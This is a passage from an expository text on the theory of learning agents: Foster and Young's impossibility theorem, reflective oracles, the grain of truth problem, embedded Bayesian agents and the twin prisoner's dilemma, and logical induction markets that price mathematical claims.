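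In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), Foster and Young dropped all restrictions on the players' prior beliefs and made the payoffs uncertain instead. Before the first round, each payoff changes by a small random amount drawn from a continuous range, and each player learns only their own payoffs. Suppose Bob is then indifferent between heads and tails only if Alice plays heads with probability 0.4871…, a number with endless random digits.

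Bob's forecast depends on the history of play. After ten rounds there are about a million possible histories, so he has at most about a million possible forecasts. The chance that any of them exactly equals 0.4871…, the value that would leave him indifferent, is zero. Bob therefore prefers one side, if only slightly, and plays it with certainty. Alice does the same. If both predicted well, each would be almost sure of the other's next move, and whoever was about to lose would switch.

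This simple version covers only players who ignore the future. Foster and Young extend it to players who discount future payoffs at any rate. They start from a two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium gives every action positive probability. If the random changes are small enough and the players learn only from observed actions, then for almost all payoffs, play doesn't come close to an equilibrium and at least one player never learns to predict the other, in the sense that the average squared error of that player's forecasts doesn't shrink to zero.

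An outside observer might not notice the failure. Suppose each player in the original game of matching pennies responds to how often the other has played heads so far. The frequencies of heads and tails then approach one half, as in equilibrium. Each player comes to believe that the other is flipping a fair coin, although typically neither ever randomises.

### An oracle that may answer at random

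Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, proposed a way for programs to find out about each other without running each other. They imagine a device, called a reflective oracle, that any program can consult. A query consists of a program T, an input x and a threshold p. It asks whether T outputs 1 on input x with probability greater than p. The program T may flip coins and may consult the same oracle. For programs that output 0 or 1, the rules are:

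- If T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle must answer yes.
- If T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the oracle must answer no.
- Otherwise the oracle may answer yes or no, or choose between them at random with any odds.

If T outputs 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3, the oracle must answer yes at every threshold below 0.7 and no at every threshold above it. At exactly 0.7, it can give either answer. If T sometimes runs forever, this freedom extends over a range of thresholds. For example, if T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never stops, the oracle can give either answer at every threshold from 0.3 to 0.5.

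Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2. It outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

If 1 − q were greater than 1/2, the oracle would have to answer yes every time, so q would be 1 and the program would never output 1. If 1 − q were less than 1/2, the oracle would have to answer no every time, so q would be 0 and the program would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so 1 − q must be exactly 1/2. The program then outputs 1 half the time, which is consistent because the oracle's rules allow it to randomise at this threshold.

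If the program uses a threshold of 0.3 instead, then by the same reasoning the oracle answers yes with probability 0.7, so the program outputs 1 with probability 0.3.

### Matching pennies with an oracle

Suppose Alice and Bob both have access to the oracle and know each other's programs. Alice asks whether Bob plays heads with probability greater than 1/2, and plays heads if the answer is yes. Bob asks whether Alice plays tails with probability greater than 1/2, and also plays heads if the answer is yes. Each can choose a side after asking the oracle one question, without running the other's program, which avoids the infinite regress of each simulating the other.

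Let a and b be the probabilities that Alice and Bob play heads. If b were greater than 1/2, Alice would always play heads. Bob would then always play tails, which would make b 0. If b were less than 1/2, Alice would always play tails and Bob would always play heads, which would make b 1. So b is 1/2. By a similar argument, a is also 1/2, and each player wins half the rounds.

This is the game's Nash equilibrium. Both players are only trying to win, and the randomness comes from the oracle's answers. If a match on heads paid Alice three times as much as a match on tails, she would be indifferent only if Bob played heads a quarter of the time. The oracle would then have to answer yes to Bob's question with probability 1/4.

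The method extends to any game whose rules a program can carry out. To choose between two actions, a player works out the expected payoff of each, on a scale from 0 to 1. If these are V₁ and V₂, the player describes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(V₁ − V₂ + 1)/2

and asks the oracle whether this is greater than 1/2. If V₁ is larger, the oracle must answer yes, and if V₂ is larger, it must answer no. If they are equal, either action is a best response. The player needs the oracle for this step because a computer that only approximates V₁ and V₂ ever more closely can never be sure that they are equal.

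### Why such an oracle exists

A candidate for a reflective oracle is an infinite list that gives, for each query, the probability of answering yes. The results of running every program with the candidate determine which probabilities the rules allow for each query. The candidate is a reflective oracle if all the probabilities in its own list are allowed.

For the program that does the opposite of what the oracle tells it, a candidate with q below 1/2 makes 1 the more likely output, so the only allowed value of q is 1. A candidate with q above 1/2 makes 0 more likely, so the only allowed value is 0. At exactly 1/2, every value from 0 to 1 is allowed, including 1/2 itself. The same jump rules out a self-consistent forecast in the contradicting world, but here q can take any value across the gap. Kakutani's extension of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem covers such jumps, and a version for infinitely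 many dimensions shows that an oracle exists that meets all the conditions at once.

A fixed-point argument of this kind doesn't provide a method for finding the oracle, but *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, by Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein, does. At stage ten, for example, its algorithm has a table of answers to the first ten queries, with each probability rounded to a multiple of 1/1,024. It runs each program in these queries for at most ten steps and checks that the results don't contradict the table. Then it looks for a table for 11 queries, with finer probabilities, that extends the current one and passes the same test with 11 steps. If there is none, it goes back and tries another table. Each stage has only finitely many possible tables, so every entry eventually converges.

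This makes the oracle limit computable, which means a program can produce guesses for each answer that converge to the right value, though nobody can tell from the guesses when they are close. No program can compute a reflective oracle outright, and programs can't in general use one to decide whether other programs ever halt.

### A class that contains its own mixture

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein solve the grain of truth problem with a class of worlds that contains one world for every program that may consult the oracle. Some of these programs run forever on some inputs, and the oracle's answers then supply the missing probability. To find out how likely a program is to output 1, an agent asks the oracle whether the probability exceeds 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. After ten questions, the agent has narrowed the probability to a range of about 0.001 without having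 to run the program.

A program with the oracle can therefore go through the whole list, find each world's probability for the next observation, and average these probabilities by weight. This program computes the mixture, so the mixture is in the class. To update the weights, the program needs the mixture's probabilities only for shorter histories, so the definition isn't circular. The weights can favour short programs, as AIXI's do. As Kusum pointed out, a deterministic oracle would leave the mixture outside the class.

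The agent can also use the oracle to compute a best response to its mixture, by the method for comparing V₁ and V₂. If Bob is a Bayesian who plans this way, he is another program with access to the oracle, so Bob and the rules of the game together form a world in Alice's class, and she gives that world positive prior weight. The same holds with Alice and Bob swapped.

Wyeth, Leike, Taylor and others found that the 2016 paper had not fully proved that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies. The theorem requires players to have beliefs about each other's strategies, and the paper had not constructed a suitable class of strategies for those beliefs. Wyeth and colleagues construct a class that contains every computable strategy, and prove that Bayesian players with beliefs over it converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium in any computable repeated game. In matching pennies, players who care little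 about the future end up playing heads about half the time.

Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply to this class because the class isn't neutral. Suppose Bob numbers all programs. In round t, he asks the oracle whether program t would be more likely to play heads than tails, then plays the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class has a number, and Bob never matches its action in the round with that number. So although Bob's strategy is in the class, no deterministic strategy in the class takes only actions that his might take.

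Foster and Young's theorem holds for almost all payoffs in a continuous range. A computer can work with only countably many payoffs, which have probability zero in that range, so the two theorems don't conflict. But players can still randomise only when two actions are exactly equal in value. Wyeth and colleagues explain that the oracle's answers about programs that don't halt make exact ties possible, because those answers affect every forecast the mixture gives. Real agents have rounding errors and noisy payoffs, so they probably can't rely on exact ties.

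### One level of computing power

The irreflexivity claim is that an agent can't hold hypotheses more computationally complex than itself. With a reflective oracle, the agent and its hypotheses have the same computational power, in the sense that each is an ordinary program with access to the same oracle. This is more power than a program has without the oracle, and it's enough for an agent to hold hypotheses about worlds that contain agents as powerful as itself.

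Even a world designed to contradict the agent can now have positive weight. Suppose the world queries the oracle on whether the agent's forecast for a one is above 1/2, then outputs a zero if the answer is yes and a one if it is no. This world is a program with the oracle, so it's in the agent's class, with a weight of 2⁻²⁰, say. Whenever the forecast differs from 1/2, the world outputs the less likely bit, and the agent loses more than one bit while the true hypothesis loses nothing. By the bound on mixtures, the agent's expected excess loss can't be more than 20 bits in total, so the forecast differs from 1/2 at most 20 times on average. In all the remaining rounds the forecast is exactly 1/2, and in the long run the world behaves like a fair coin.

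The agent still gives zero weight to worlds that need more power than the oracle provides. With the limit-computable oracle, these include a world that goes through all programs and prints whether each ever halts. So the agent still has a dogmatic belief about the world's complexity, but this belief no longer excludes other agents like itself.

The result is about what programs can compute with no limit on their running time. An agent with one second to act can't wait for a series of guesses to converge. Wyeth and colleagues suggest a looser connection to real agents. People have limited computing power, so they have to stop somewhere when they reason about each other's reasoning, and a reflective oracle is one possible model of where they stop.

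### When the players don't know the game

Kalai and Lehrer's players know the rules and their own payoffs. If they also have to learn the game, a grain of truth may not be enough. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* gives an example in which Alice keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, and Bob always plays heads. Alice wins two thirds of the rounds. She could win all of them by always playing heads, and Bob could win all of them by playing the opposite of her pattern.

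Neither player changes, because each believes that deviating from their current pattern would very probably mean earning nothing ever again. Both assign positive probability to the truth, but neither ever tries anything that would provide evidence for it. The agent that never opened the right-hand door had the same problem, except that its hypotheses didn't include the truth.

Thompson sampling, in which an AIXI variant picks a hypothesis at random and acts on it for a while, avoids this by adding exploration. If all the players use it with the class of oracle worlds, then in any computable game, the probability that each player is within a given margin of a best response approaches one, however small the margin. The players don't need to know at first that the others exist. Their strategies can be limit computable, because a limit-computable oracle exists.

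The players may still be wrong about situations that never come up, so they might respond badly if one did. The theorem also describes only what happens in the limit and gives no bound on how many rounds convergence takes.

### Whose oracle?

Kosoy objects that there are many reflective oracles and all the agents have to use the same one. The rules often allow an oracle to give more than one answer, and which answer it gives can determine what the players do. Suppose Alice and Bob want to meet at a café or in a park but can't talk beforehand. Each asks the oracle whether the other will go to the café with probability greater than 1/2, and goes there if the answer is yes. An oracle that always answers yes to both questions follows the rules, since both then go to the café. So do an oracle that always answers no and one that answers each question at random with even odds.

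If Alice's oracle answers yes and Bob's answers no, she waits at the café and he waits in the park, though both were certain they would meet. The theorems rule this out by assuming that all the players share the same oracle.

If the two try again every day, Alice may discover that Bob always goes to the park. Her class contains this pattern because it contains every computable pattern, whichever reflective oracle she uses. But Bob's oracle may also lead him to behave in ways that no program with Alice's oracle can reproduce. For any probability distribution over sequences, there is a reflective oracle that allows some program to compute it. If Bob's strategy is outside Alice's class, she is no longer guaranteed to learn to predict him.

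Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify. They speculate that it might be reasonable for agents that partly cooperate, such as members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. In the meeting example, a local custom of meeting at the café would serve the same purpose as the oracle, but the theory doesn't explain how agents would arrive at such a custom. The assumption is easier to accept for a single agent that uses one oracle to predict both itself and its world.

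## An agent that predicts its own actions together with the world

Alice and Bob learn to predict each other, but each treats their own moves as inputs that their hypotheses don't predict. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues, "embedded Bayesian agents" instead hold hypotheses about whole universes. A universe is a complete rule for both the agent's actions and its observations, so the agent starts out unsure what it will do as well as what world it is in.

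### Forecasting an action before taking it

A history x now consists of alternating actions and observations, and its probability under the mixture M is the weighted average of the probabilities that the universes assign to it. M(a | x) is the probability that the agent will take action a next, and Meulemans and colleagues call this part of the mixture the self-model. M(e | x, a) is the probability that the agent will observe e after taking action a. The agent updates the weights after each action and again after each observation.

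To plan, the agent sets the self-model aside and puts a candidate policy π in its place. The probability of the history a₁e₁a₂e₂ is then

π(a₁) · M(e₁ | a₁) · π(a₂ | a₁e₁) · M(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂),

and longer histories continue in the same way. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected total reward, where later rewards count for less. Every action needs some positive probability in the mixture, because otherwise M(e | x, a) would be undefined. One universe that produces everything at random is enough to ensure this.

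AIXI's hypotheses, by contrast, describe only how the world responds to each action, so taking an action never changes their weights. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter listed "actions as random variables" as an open question and thought one alternative to AIXI's mixture still seemed possible.

Suppose an agent presses a green or a red button every day and earns a coin if a lamp then lights up. Neither button affects the lamp. The agent gives equal weight to two universes. In the first, it presses green 90 percent of the time and the lamp lights up on 80 percent of days. In the second, it presses green 10 percent of the time and the lamp lights up on 20 percent of days. Pressing green raises the weight of the first universe to 0.9, so the forecast for the lamp becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.74. Pressing red lowers the forecast to 0.26, so the agent presses green. An agent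 like AIXI, with the same two hypotheses about the lamp, would forecast 0.5 either way.

If the lamp really lights up on only 20 percent of days, the embedded agent never finds out. It presses green every day, and a green press is nine times as likely in the first universe as in the second. A dark lamp is four times as likely in the second universe as in the first, so a dark day still favours the first universe by 9 to 4. After ten dark days in a row, the agent is more than 99.9 percent sure that it lives in the universe where the lamp usually lights up.

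The true universe, where the agent always presses green and the lamp lights up on 20 percent of days, is missing from the class. Adding it doesn't help. Suppose all three universes start with equal weight and the agent plans one day at a time. It presses green on the first day and red on the second, whether or not the lamp lit up on the first. If the lamp stayed dark, for example, the agent gives it a 30 percent chance of lighting up after green and 32 percent after red. Pressing red rules out the added universe, in which the agent never presses red. The agent then goes back to green and to its old mistake, which is the same trouble the farm's programmer had.

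An embedded agent has a grain of truth only if its hypothesis class contains the universe it is part of, and that universe includes the agent planning with the same class.

### Self-AIXI and its missing proof

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, came close to this problem. It has one mixture over worlds, which it updates only on observations, and a separate mixture over policies it might be following, which it updates only on its own actions. It chooses the action that leads to the most reward if it afterwards behaves as the policy mixture predicts. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that people may plan this way too, since they plan without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

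Looking one step ahead can be enough because the self-model learns. At first, the agent improves only on the next action it expects itself to take. Once the self-model has learned to predict such improvements, the next improvement builds on those predictions. Catt and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to that of AIXI, which plans infinitely far ahead. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) adds that the agent still has to explore enough to learn about its world.

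One assumption was that the policies in Self-AIXI's self-model include its own. Catt and colleagues didn't construct a class for which this holds. In 2025, both Meulemans and colleagues and Wyeth and colleagues did so with reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that consult the same oracle.

Self-AIXI can still fail to converge to AIXI's behaviour. Suppose that every morning an agent can either take three coins or enter a corridor where two correct turns lead to eight coins. It expects to make each turn at random, so it values entering at 8 × 1/4 = 2 coins and takes the three coins every day. Its self-model predicts this perfectly, but the agent never gets any evidence about what it would do in the corridor. An agent that looked two steps ahead would value entering at four coins and go in, but it would also take the three coins if the corridor were longer.

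Catt and colleagues gave a condition that rules out such cases and conjectured that every reasonable hypothesis class meets it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* disproves the conjecture. For an agent that looks any fixed number of steps ahead, there is a computable world and a simplicity prior for which the agent never learns to act as well as its beliefs allow, even though it has a grain of truth. Cole Wyeth had pointed to the same failure in a forum post, without a rigorous proof. The prior in the theorem depends on a specially chosen programming language, so the result doesn't show that the failure is common. Agents that look further ahead as time passes avoid the failure.

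### Two kinds of oracle

Meulemans and colleagues give two constructions of a class that contains its own agents. The first extends the reflective-oracle results to whole universes. Its class contains every computable universe and those computable only with the oracle. An embedded agent can be a program with the oracle even if it plans infinitely far ahead. If such agents interact in a world that a program with the oracle can run, the agents and the world together form a universe in the class. The agents can have different priors, as long as they share the oracle.

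The drawback is that the oracle's answers about programs that never finish are partly arbitrary, which changes the mixture in ways unrelated to how simple each universe is.

The second construction, the reflective universal inductor, avoids this. Its oracle answers questions only about the mixture, such as "given this history, is the probability that the next bit is a one greater than 0.3?" The mixture averages over programs that may query the oracle, so the oracle's answers affect the probabilities being asked about. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent set of answers exists. As with a reflective oracle, the answer may be random when the probability exactly equals the threshold. Programs that get stuck add nothing to the mixture from that point on.

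In exchange, before computing each output bit, a program has to set a limit on the number of questions it will ask. It can allow enough questions for a rough plan over a few steps, but it can't always compare two actions exactly, because that may take infinitely many questions. The agents in this construction therefore plan approximately, looking further ahead with smaller errors as time passes. They must also all use the same prior. It isn't known whether a given prior has only one inductor of this kind.

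### The twin prisoner's dilemma

An embedded agent's actions can be evidence about other agents that resemble it. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. The agent's payoffs are:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

If the agent believes its opponent will cooperate with probability p whatever the agent does, it expects 2p from cooperating and 1 + 2p from defecting. Defecting is better by 1 for every p, and mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium. But if the agent is certain that its opponent will make the same choice, it expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

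The agent may also be unsure whether it faces a copy. Suppose it thinks the opponent is a copy with probability s, and otherwise an independent player who cooperates with probability p. Its expected payoffs are

cooperate: 2s + 2(1 − s)p

defect: 1 + 2(1 − s)p.

The agent expects 2s − 1 more from cooperating than from defecting, so cooperating is better whenever s is above one half. If s is 0.7 and p is 0.4, the agent expects 1.64 from cooperating and 1.24 from defecting.

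Meulemans and colleagues show that two copies can discover their similarity by playing repeatedly, even if each cares only about the current round. Suppose each starts with a 10 percent credence that it faces a copy. If the opponent isn't a copy, the two players' policies are independent draws from the same prior. That prior gives 4 percent of its weight to policies that keep defecting as long as both players have defected so far. Of the rest, half goes to policies that cooperate in the first round, a quarter to policies that wait until the second, and so on.

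If both agents start with a 10 percent probability of facing a copy, they defect in the first round. Since they run the same program with the same prior, they make the same choice in every later round. A policy drawn from the prior defects four times in a row with probability 0.1. Two copies share a single draw, so they both defect for four rounds with probability 0.1, while two independent players need two such draws, which has probability 0.01. After four rounds, each agent's probability of facing a copy has therefore risen to about 53 percent, and both cooperate from the fifth round on. If they had started below about 3.8 percent, they would have defected forever.

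A simplicity prior gives an agent some reason to start with a higher probability that its opponent is a copy. If the agent's program takes 1,000 bits to describe, a universe with two copies of it takes little more than 1,000 bits, whereas one with two unrelated programs of that length takes about 2,000. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in every simplicity prior of the Solomonoff type, the agent's policy carries information about its world, and that for some pairs of policy and world this link is arbitrarily strong. This doesn't determine how likely a particular opponent is to be a copy, which decides whether the agents above cooperate.

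An agent that takes into account the links between itself and its world predicts at least as well, on average over the universes in the prior, as one with separate beliefs about the two. It may do worse in a particular universe.

### Subjective embedded equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium can't describe the outcome in which the two copies cooperate, because each could earn more by defecting if the other's choice stayed the same. Meulemans and colleagues therefore define a subjective embedded equilibrium, which has two conditions:

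- Each agent's policy is a best response to its own mixture over universes, with its actions counted as evidence.
- Each agent's mixture gives the correct probabilities for what it will do and observe.

In the approximate version, the probabilities may be wrong by up to ε for any event in the whole future. The convergence theorem covers games that the agents repeat forever while seeing all past actions. It assumes that each agent's prior has a grain of truth about the universe it lives in, including its own policy, and that its mixture leaves every action possible after every history. Then, for any ε, there is a time after which, with probability greater than 1 − ε, the agents' policies and beliefs are in this approximate equilibrium. In more general settings, where agents have private observations, they converge to a similar equilibrium that allows for correlations between their histories.

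Cooperating forever and defecting forever both satisfy the definition in the twin prisoner's dilemma, so the theorem doesn't predict which one the agents will reach. An agent's beliefs about actions it never takes can also change which action is better. Suppose an agent gives probability 0.99 to both players cooperating and 0.01 to both defecting. If it defects, it expects its copy to defect too, so cooperating is better. Now suppose the remaining 0.01 goes instead to the agent defecting while its opponent cooperates. Defecting then has an expected payoff of 3 and is better. As the smaller probability approaches zero, both beliefs approach certainty that both players will cooperate, but the better action under one is still the worse action under the other.

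*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that when the agents also have to learn what rewards they will get, any combination of deterministic policies, however bad, is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs. An agent may believe that any change would be disastrous and, like Alice when she didn't know the game, never test that belief.

The paper also defines a stricter embedded equilibrium, in which all the agents share one account of what a change in one agent's behaviour would imply about the others. Every Nash equilibrium of a repeated game is an embedded equilibrium under a suitable account. Mutual cooperation between twins is also an embedded equilibrium if the account treats them as copies. Under the same conditions as before, agents with identical mixtures end up behaving almost as they would in an embedded equilibrium.

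### Whether an action counts as evidence

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should treat its own choice as evidence in this way. Causal decision theorists think it should consider only what the choice causes. In their view, an agent can't change its copy's decision by cooperating, and it earns 1 more by defecting whatever the copy does. Evidential decision theorists reply that evidential reasoners earn 2 against their copies, whereas causal reasoners earn 1.

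Meulemans and colleagues favor the evidential view. They argue that treating an action as an outside intervention makes sense if the agent is separate from the system it models. But an embedded agent's choice is one of the events inside that system, and the agent predicts less accurately if it ignores what its choice indicates about similar agents.

The lamp is an awkward case for this argument. The agent prefers the green button only because pressing it is evidence of a good outcome, and its beliefs about its own habits keep it from learning how rarely the lamp lights up. If it had a grain of truth, its forecasts would become accurate for the button it actually presses, but not necessarily for the other button. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, in which an embedded agent may take any departure from its usual behaviour as evidence that it lives in a universe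 with low rewards, and so never depart from it.

The difference from an agent like AIXI is smaller than the twin example suggests. AIXI's observations come after its action, so it can hold the hypothesis that its opponent copies that action. Meulemans and colleagues show that an agent with separate beliefs about itself and its world also learns to cooperate with its twin if it gives this hypothesis enough weight. It cooperates because it wrongly believes that its action causes the twin's. They consider a high weight on the copying hypothesis harder to justify than a high weight on the hypothesis that the agents are identical. This is debatable, because "the opponent does what I do" is a very short rule.

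### What remains without an oracle

With either oracle, the agent's hypothesis class contains an exact description of its universe, including its own program. The agent doesn't know at first which hypothesis is true, but its forecasts of its own actions converge to the correct probabilities. As with Alice and Bob, this depends on the oracle, so no ordinary computer can run the agents or their full hypothesis class.

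The earlier argument about positive weight implies that an agent on an ordinary computer would need a predictor that can identify almost all of the agent's actions in a single run. Suppose the agent and its world are deterministic, its actions are single bits, and its prior gives their joint universe a weight of 2⁻²⁰. One run of the predictor then identifies the agent's next action in all but at most 20 rounds. In every other round, a planner that runs the predictor a million times before choosing only arrives at the action that a single run would have given.

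An agent on an ordinary computer can therefore have a grain of truth about itself only if its planning eventually becomes this easy to predict. The twins in the repeated game meet this condition without an oracle, because they defect four times and then always cooperate. A class of simple policies contains that behaviour, even though Bayesian planners produce it. An agent that keeps facing new problems that each take a long search to solve would probably not meet this condition.

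Meulemans and colleagues compare their agents to large language models, which can also predict sequences containing both their own actions and their observations. A trained model predicts without simulating other agents step by step, so it avoids an infinite regress. But developers train such models on batches of separate episodes, making small adjustments to reduce prediction errors, whereas the theory requires exact Bayesian updating over one unbroken history. Meulemans and colleagues think any practical approximation will probably lack a grain of truth, and they leave open how much of the benefit would remain.

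Meulemans and colleagues name two other limits of the theory. It doesn't cover how an agent could safely change its own decision procedure or goals. It also relies on a shared oracle, as the theorems about Alice and Bob do. The researchers hope that future methods will let agents reach roughly consistent predictions of each other without one.

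## A betting market that prices claims it cannot yet compute

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that an ordinary computer can run in principle, unlike an agent that depends on an oracle. The algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical claims, including claims about what a program will output, and revises them as it keeps computing.

Standard probability theory has no place for probabilities between 0 and 1 on claims that a computation could settle. Take the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, and anything that follows from a certainty is also certain. A perfect Bayesian who is sure of the axioms therefore gives the claim probability 1 if it's true and 0 if it's false. For someone who hasn't computed the digit, 1/10 is a more sensible answer. Demski and Garrabrant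 described this kind of uncertainty in embedded agents as "logical uncertainty".

### The market and its traders

The algorithm treats each probability as a price. A share in a claim pays one dollar if the claim is true and nothing if it's false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 0.3. Every day the market sets new prices and must buy or sell shares at those prices. A slow but reliable process publishes proofs. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

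Each trader is a program whose running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Each day it places an order stating how many shares of each claim it will buy or sell at each possible set of prices. The order must be continuous in the prices, so a tiny change in a price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale.

A trader exploits the market if its possible profit grows without limit while its possible loss stays bounded. Both are calculated over every combination of true and false claims that the published proofs haven't yet ruled out. Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most five dollars, and from then on it gains 50 cents a day. A trader can also profit from claims that nobody ever proves. If a proof shows that at least one of two claims is true, and their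 shares cost 20 and 30 cents, then one share of each costs 50 cents in total, and the pair is worth at least a dollar.

Garrabrant and colleagues call a market a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it. This relaxes a requirement from an old argument for probability theory, which holds that a rational person's odds should never let a bookmaker win for certain. A bookmaker who has computed one more digit of π can always win for certain against somebody who hasn't, so the new criterion counts only betting strategies that an efficient program can find.

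### One day of trading

On day n, the algorithm runs the first n programs on a list that includes every efficient trader. A program that exceeds its time limit places no order. The algorithm then shrinks any order that might lose more than the trader has left in its budget, and it shuts out a trader that may already have lost its whole budget. Because a good strategy might need to survive large temporary losses, the algorithm enters every trader many times, with budgets of one dollar, two dollars and so on. It gives the kth trader with a budget of b dollars a weight of 2^(−k−b) and adds all the weighted orders together.

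Next, it searches for prices at which the combined order can make almost no profit. Suppose there is one claim and two traders. At a price of p dollars, the first trader buys 2(0.7 − p) shares and the second buys 0.1 − p shares, where a negative number means a sale. Together they buy 1.5 − 3p shares, which is zero when p is 0.5. At 50 cents, the first trader buys 0.4 of a share and the second sells the same amount. If the claim is true, the first gains 20 cents, the second loses 20 cents, and the market breaks even.

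With many claims, an order for one may depend on the prices of the others. A rule could raise the price of any claim the traders would buy on balance and lower the price of any they would sell, while keeping every price between zero and a dollar. Because the orders vary continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the traders together buy only claims that already cost a dollar and sell only claims that cost nothing, so they can't gain. The algorithm searches lists of prices until it finds one close enough to such a set that the combined order can earn at most 2^(−n) dollars, whichever claims are true.

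The combined order therefore earns less than one dollar over all the days. The weights and budgets limit the traders' total losses to two dollars. If a single trader's profit could grow without limit, its weighted share would eventually exceed three dollars, and the combined order would have earned more than one dollar, which is a contradiction. So no efficient trader can exploit the market.

The budgets work much like the weights in a Bayesian mixture. Traders that predict well can make larger bets, so they gain influence on prices while those that predict badly lose it.

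### A distant digit of π

Garrabrant and colleagues consider a series of claims that the digits of π in certain positions are sevens. The positions come from the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. In its usual version, the first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth has more digits than any computer could store. The claims are quick to write down, but checking them soon becomes hopeless.

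The price of the nth claim on day n tends to 10 cents, provided that no efficient method, even one that uses the market's own prices, can select claims in advance among which sevens are more or less common than one in ten. The digits of π seem to meet this condition, though nobody has proved it. If the price stayed at 15 cents, a trader that sold one share in each of 100 claims would receive 15 dollars and eventually pay out about 10. It would have to keep few bets open at a time, because it must be able to cover a seven for every digit that nobody has computed yet.

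A harder series comes in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 claims and so on. The claims in each block are all true if a distant digit chosen for that block is even, and all false if it is odd. The proportion of true claims so far can swing back and forth forever, as the coin watcher's forecasts did. If the digits are unpredictable, the market's price for the nth claim on day n still tends to 50 cents. These prices look badly calibrated at the end of a long block, because most of the claims so far have turned out the same way, but no efficient trader could have predicted which way. If the blocks followed an easy rule, as the coin watcher's runs did, the prices would approach the truth.

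### A sentence about its own price

For each day n, logicians can also construct a claim that means "on day n, the price of this claim is below 80 cents". If the price that day is 70 cents, the claim is true, and a trader that bought a share gains 30 cents. If the price is 90 cents, the claim is false, and a trader that sold a share gains 90 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price tends to 80 cents, or to whatever threshold p the claim mentions.

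The claim is still true at a price just below 80 cents, so a trader that bought only below 80 cents and sold only at or above it would win every time. The continuity requirement rules out such a trader because its order would have to jump at 80 cents. The market can therefore settle so close to the threshold that the permitted traders can't tell which side the price is on. In the long run, the proportion of these claims that are true keeps returning close to 80 percent.

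With a threshold of 50 cents, the claims behave like the world that contradicts an agent's forecasts. The market's log loss approaches one bit per day, the least that any forecaster can lose in such a world. The market therefore still predicts these claims no better than chance, and has only removed any bias that a trader with limited precision could exploit. The traders' limited precision serves the same purpose as randomising does for a calibrated forecaster or a reflective oracle.

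### Programs that nobody has run yet

Suppose a very slow program takes a number n as input and always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. Running the program on one input proves the claim for that input, but the run for input 100 might take a million days. The price on day n of "the output for n is 0, 1 or 2" still approaches one dollar as n grows. If the price kept falling below 95 cents, a trader could buy a share, wait for the run to finish, collect at least 5 cents in profit and start again.

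The market's prices also come to reflect how claims relate to one another. The prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" come to add up to a dollar, even while they don't indicate which claim is true. If an error message from a second program always means that the first will output 0, the price of "the first program outputs 0" comes to be at least as high as the price of "the second program gives an error message". An efficient program must be able to write down the claims in such a series, but the programs those claims describe can take any amount of time to run.

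Similar theorems cover whether programs halt. For an efficiently generated list of programs that all halt, the day-n price of "program n halts" tends to a dollar. If none of the programs on a list ever halts, that price may not tend to zero, because there may be no proof that they run forever. But the day-n price of "program n halts within f(n) steps" tends to zero for every computable function f, however fast it grows. These theorems don't contradict Turing's proof that no program can decide in general which programs halt, because they describe long-run prices across a whole list and guarantee nothing about any single program.

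### Trusting later prices

A logical inductor also learns to price claims about its own prices. If it gives even odds to a claim's price being 20 or 60 cents next month, it learns to price the claim at about 40 cents today. It does not keep pricing a claim well below the price it predicts for later.

Suppose a claim costs 30 cents today. Conditional on its price rising above 95 cents next year, the market gives it a probability of at least about 0.95. In effect, the market treats its later prices as better informed than its current ones. Garrabrant and colleagues state this theorem with a threshold that takes effect gradually, because a sharp threshold would fail for some claims about prices. For example, the claim "next year's price for this claim will be below 50 cents" is false if that price is at least 50 cents, so conditional on such a price, the market gives the claim a probability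 near 0.

Löb's theorem made it hard for the delivery robot to trust a successor, because a consistent agent can't assume that whatever it will prove is true. A logical inductor instead learns to rely on its later prices approximately, and the approximation improves over time. But this result covers only later prices of the same market, so the robot couldn't use it to decide whether to trust a successor with a new design, or any successor's decisions.

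### Whether the market escapes the limit

The market assigns sensible probabilities to the results of computations far longer than any it has run, and even to claims about its own prices, though its traders can't compute those prices. Suppose an efficient program could compute the price of each claim of the form "my price today is below 80 cents". It could then determine which of these claims are true, and list every true claim and the denial of every false one. The price of everything on this list would have to tend to a dollar. But the price of the claims tends to 80 cents, and the price of their denials to 20 cents. So no efficient program can compute the prices, however the market sets them.

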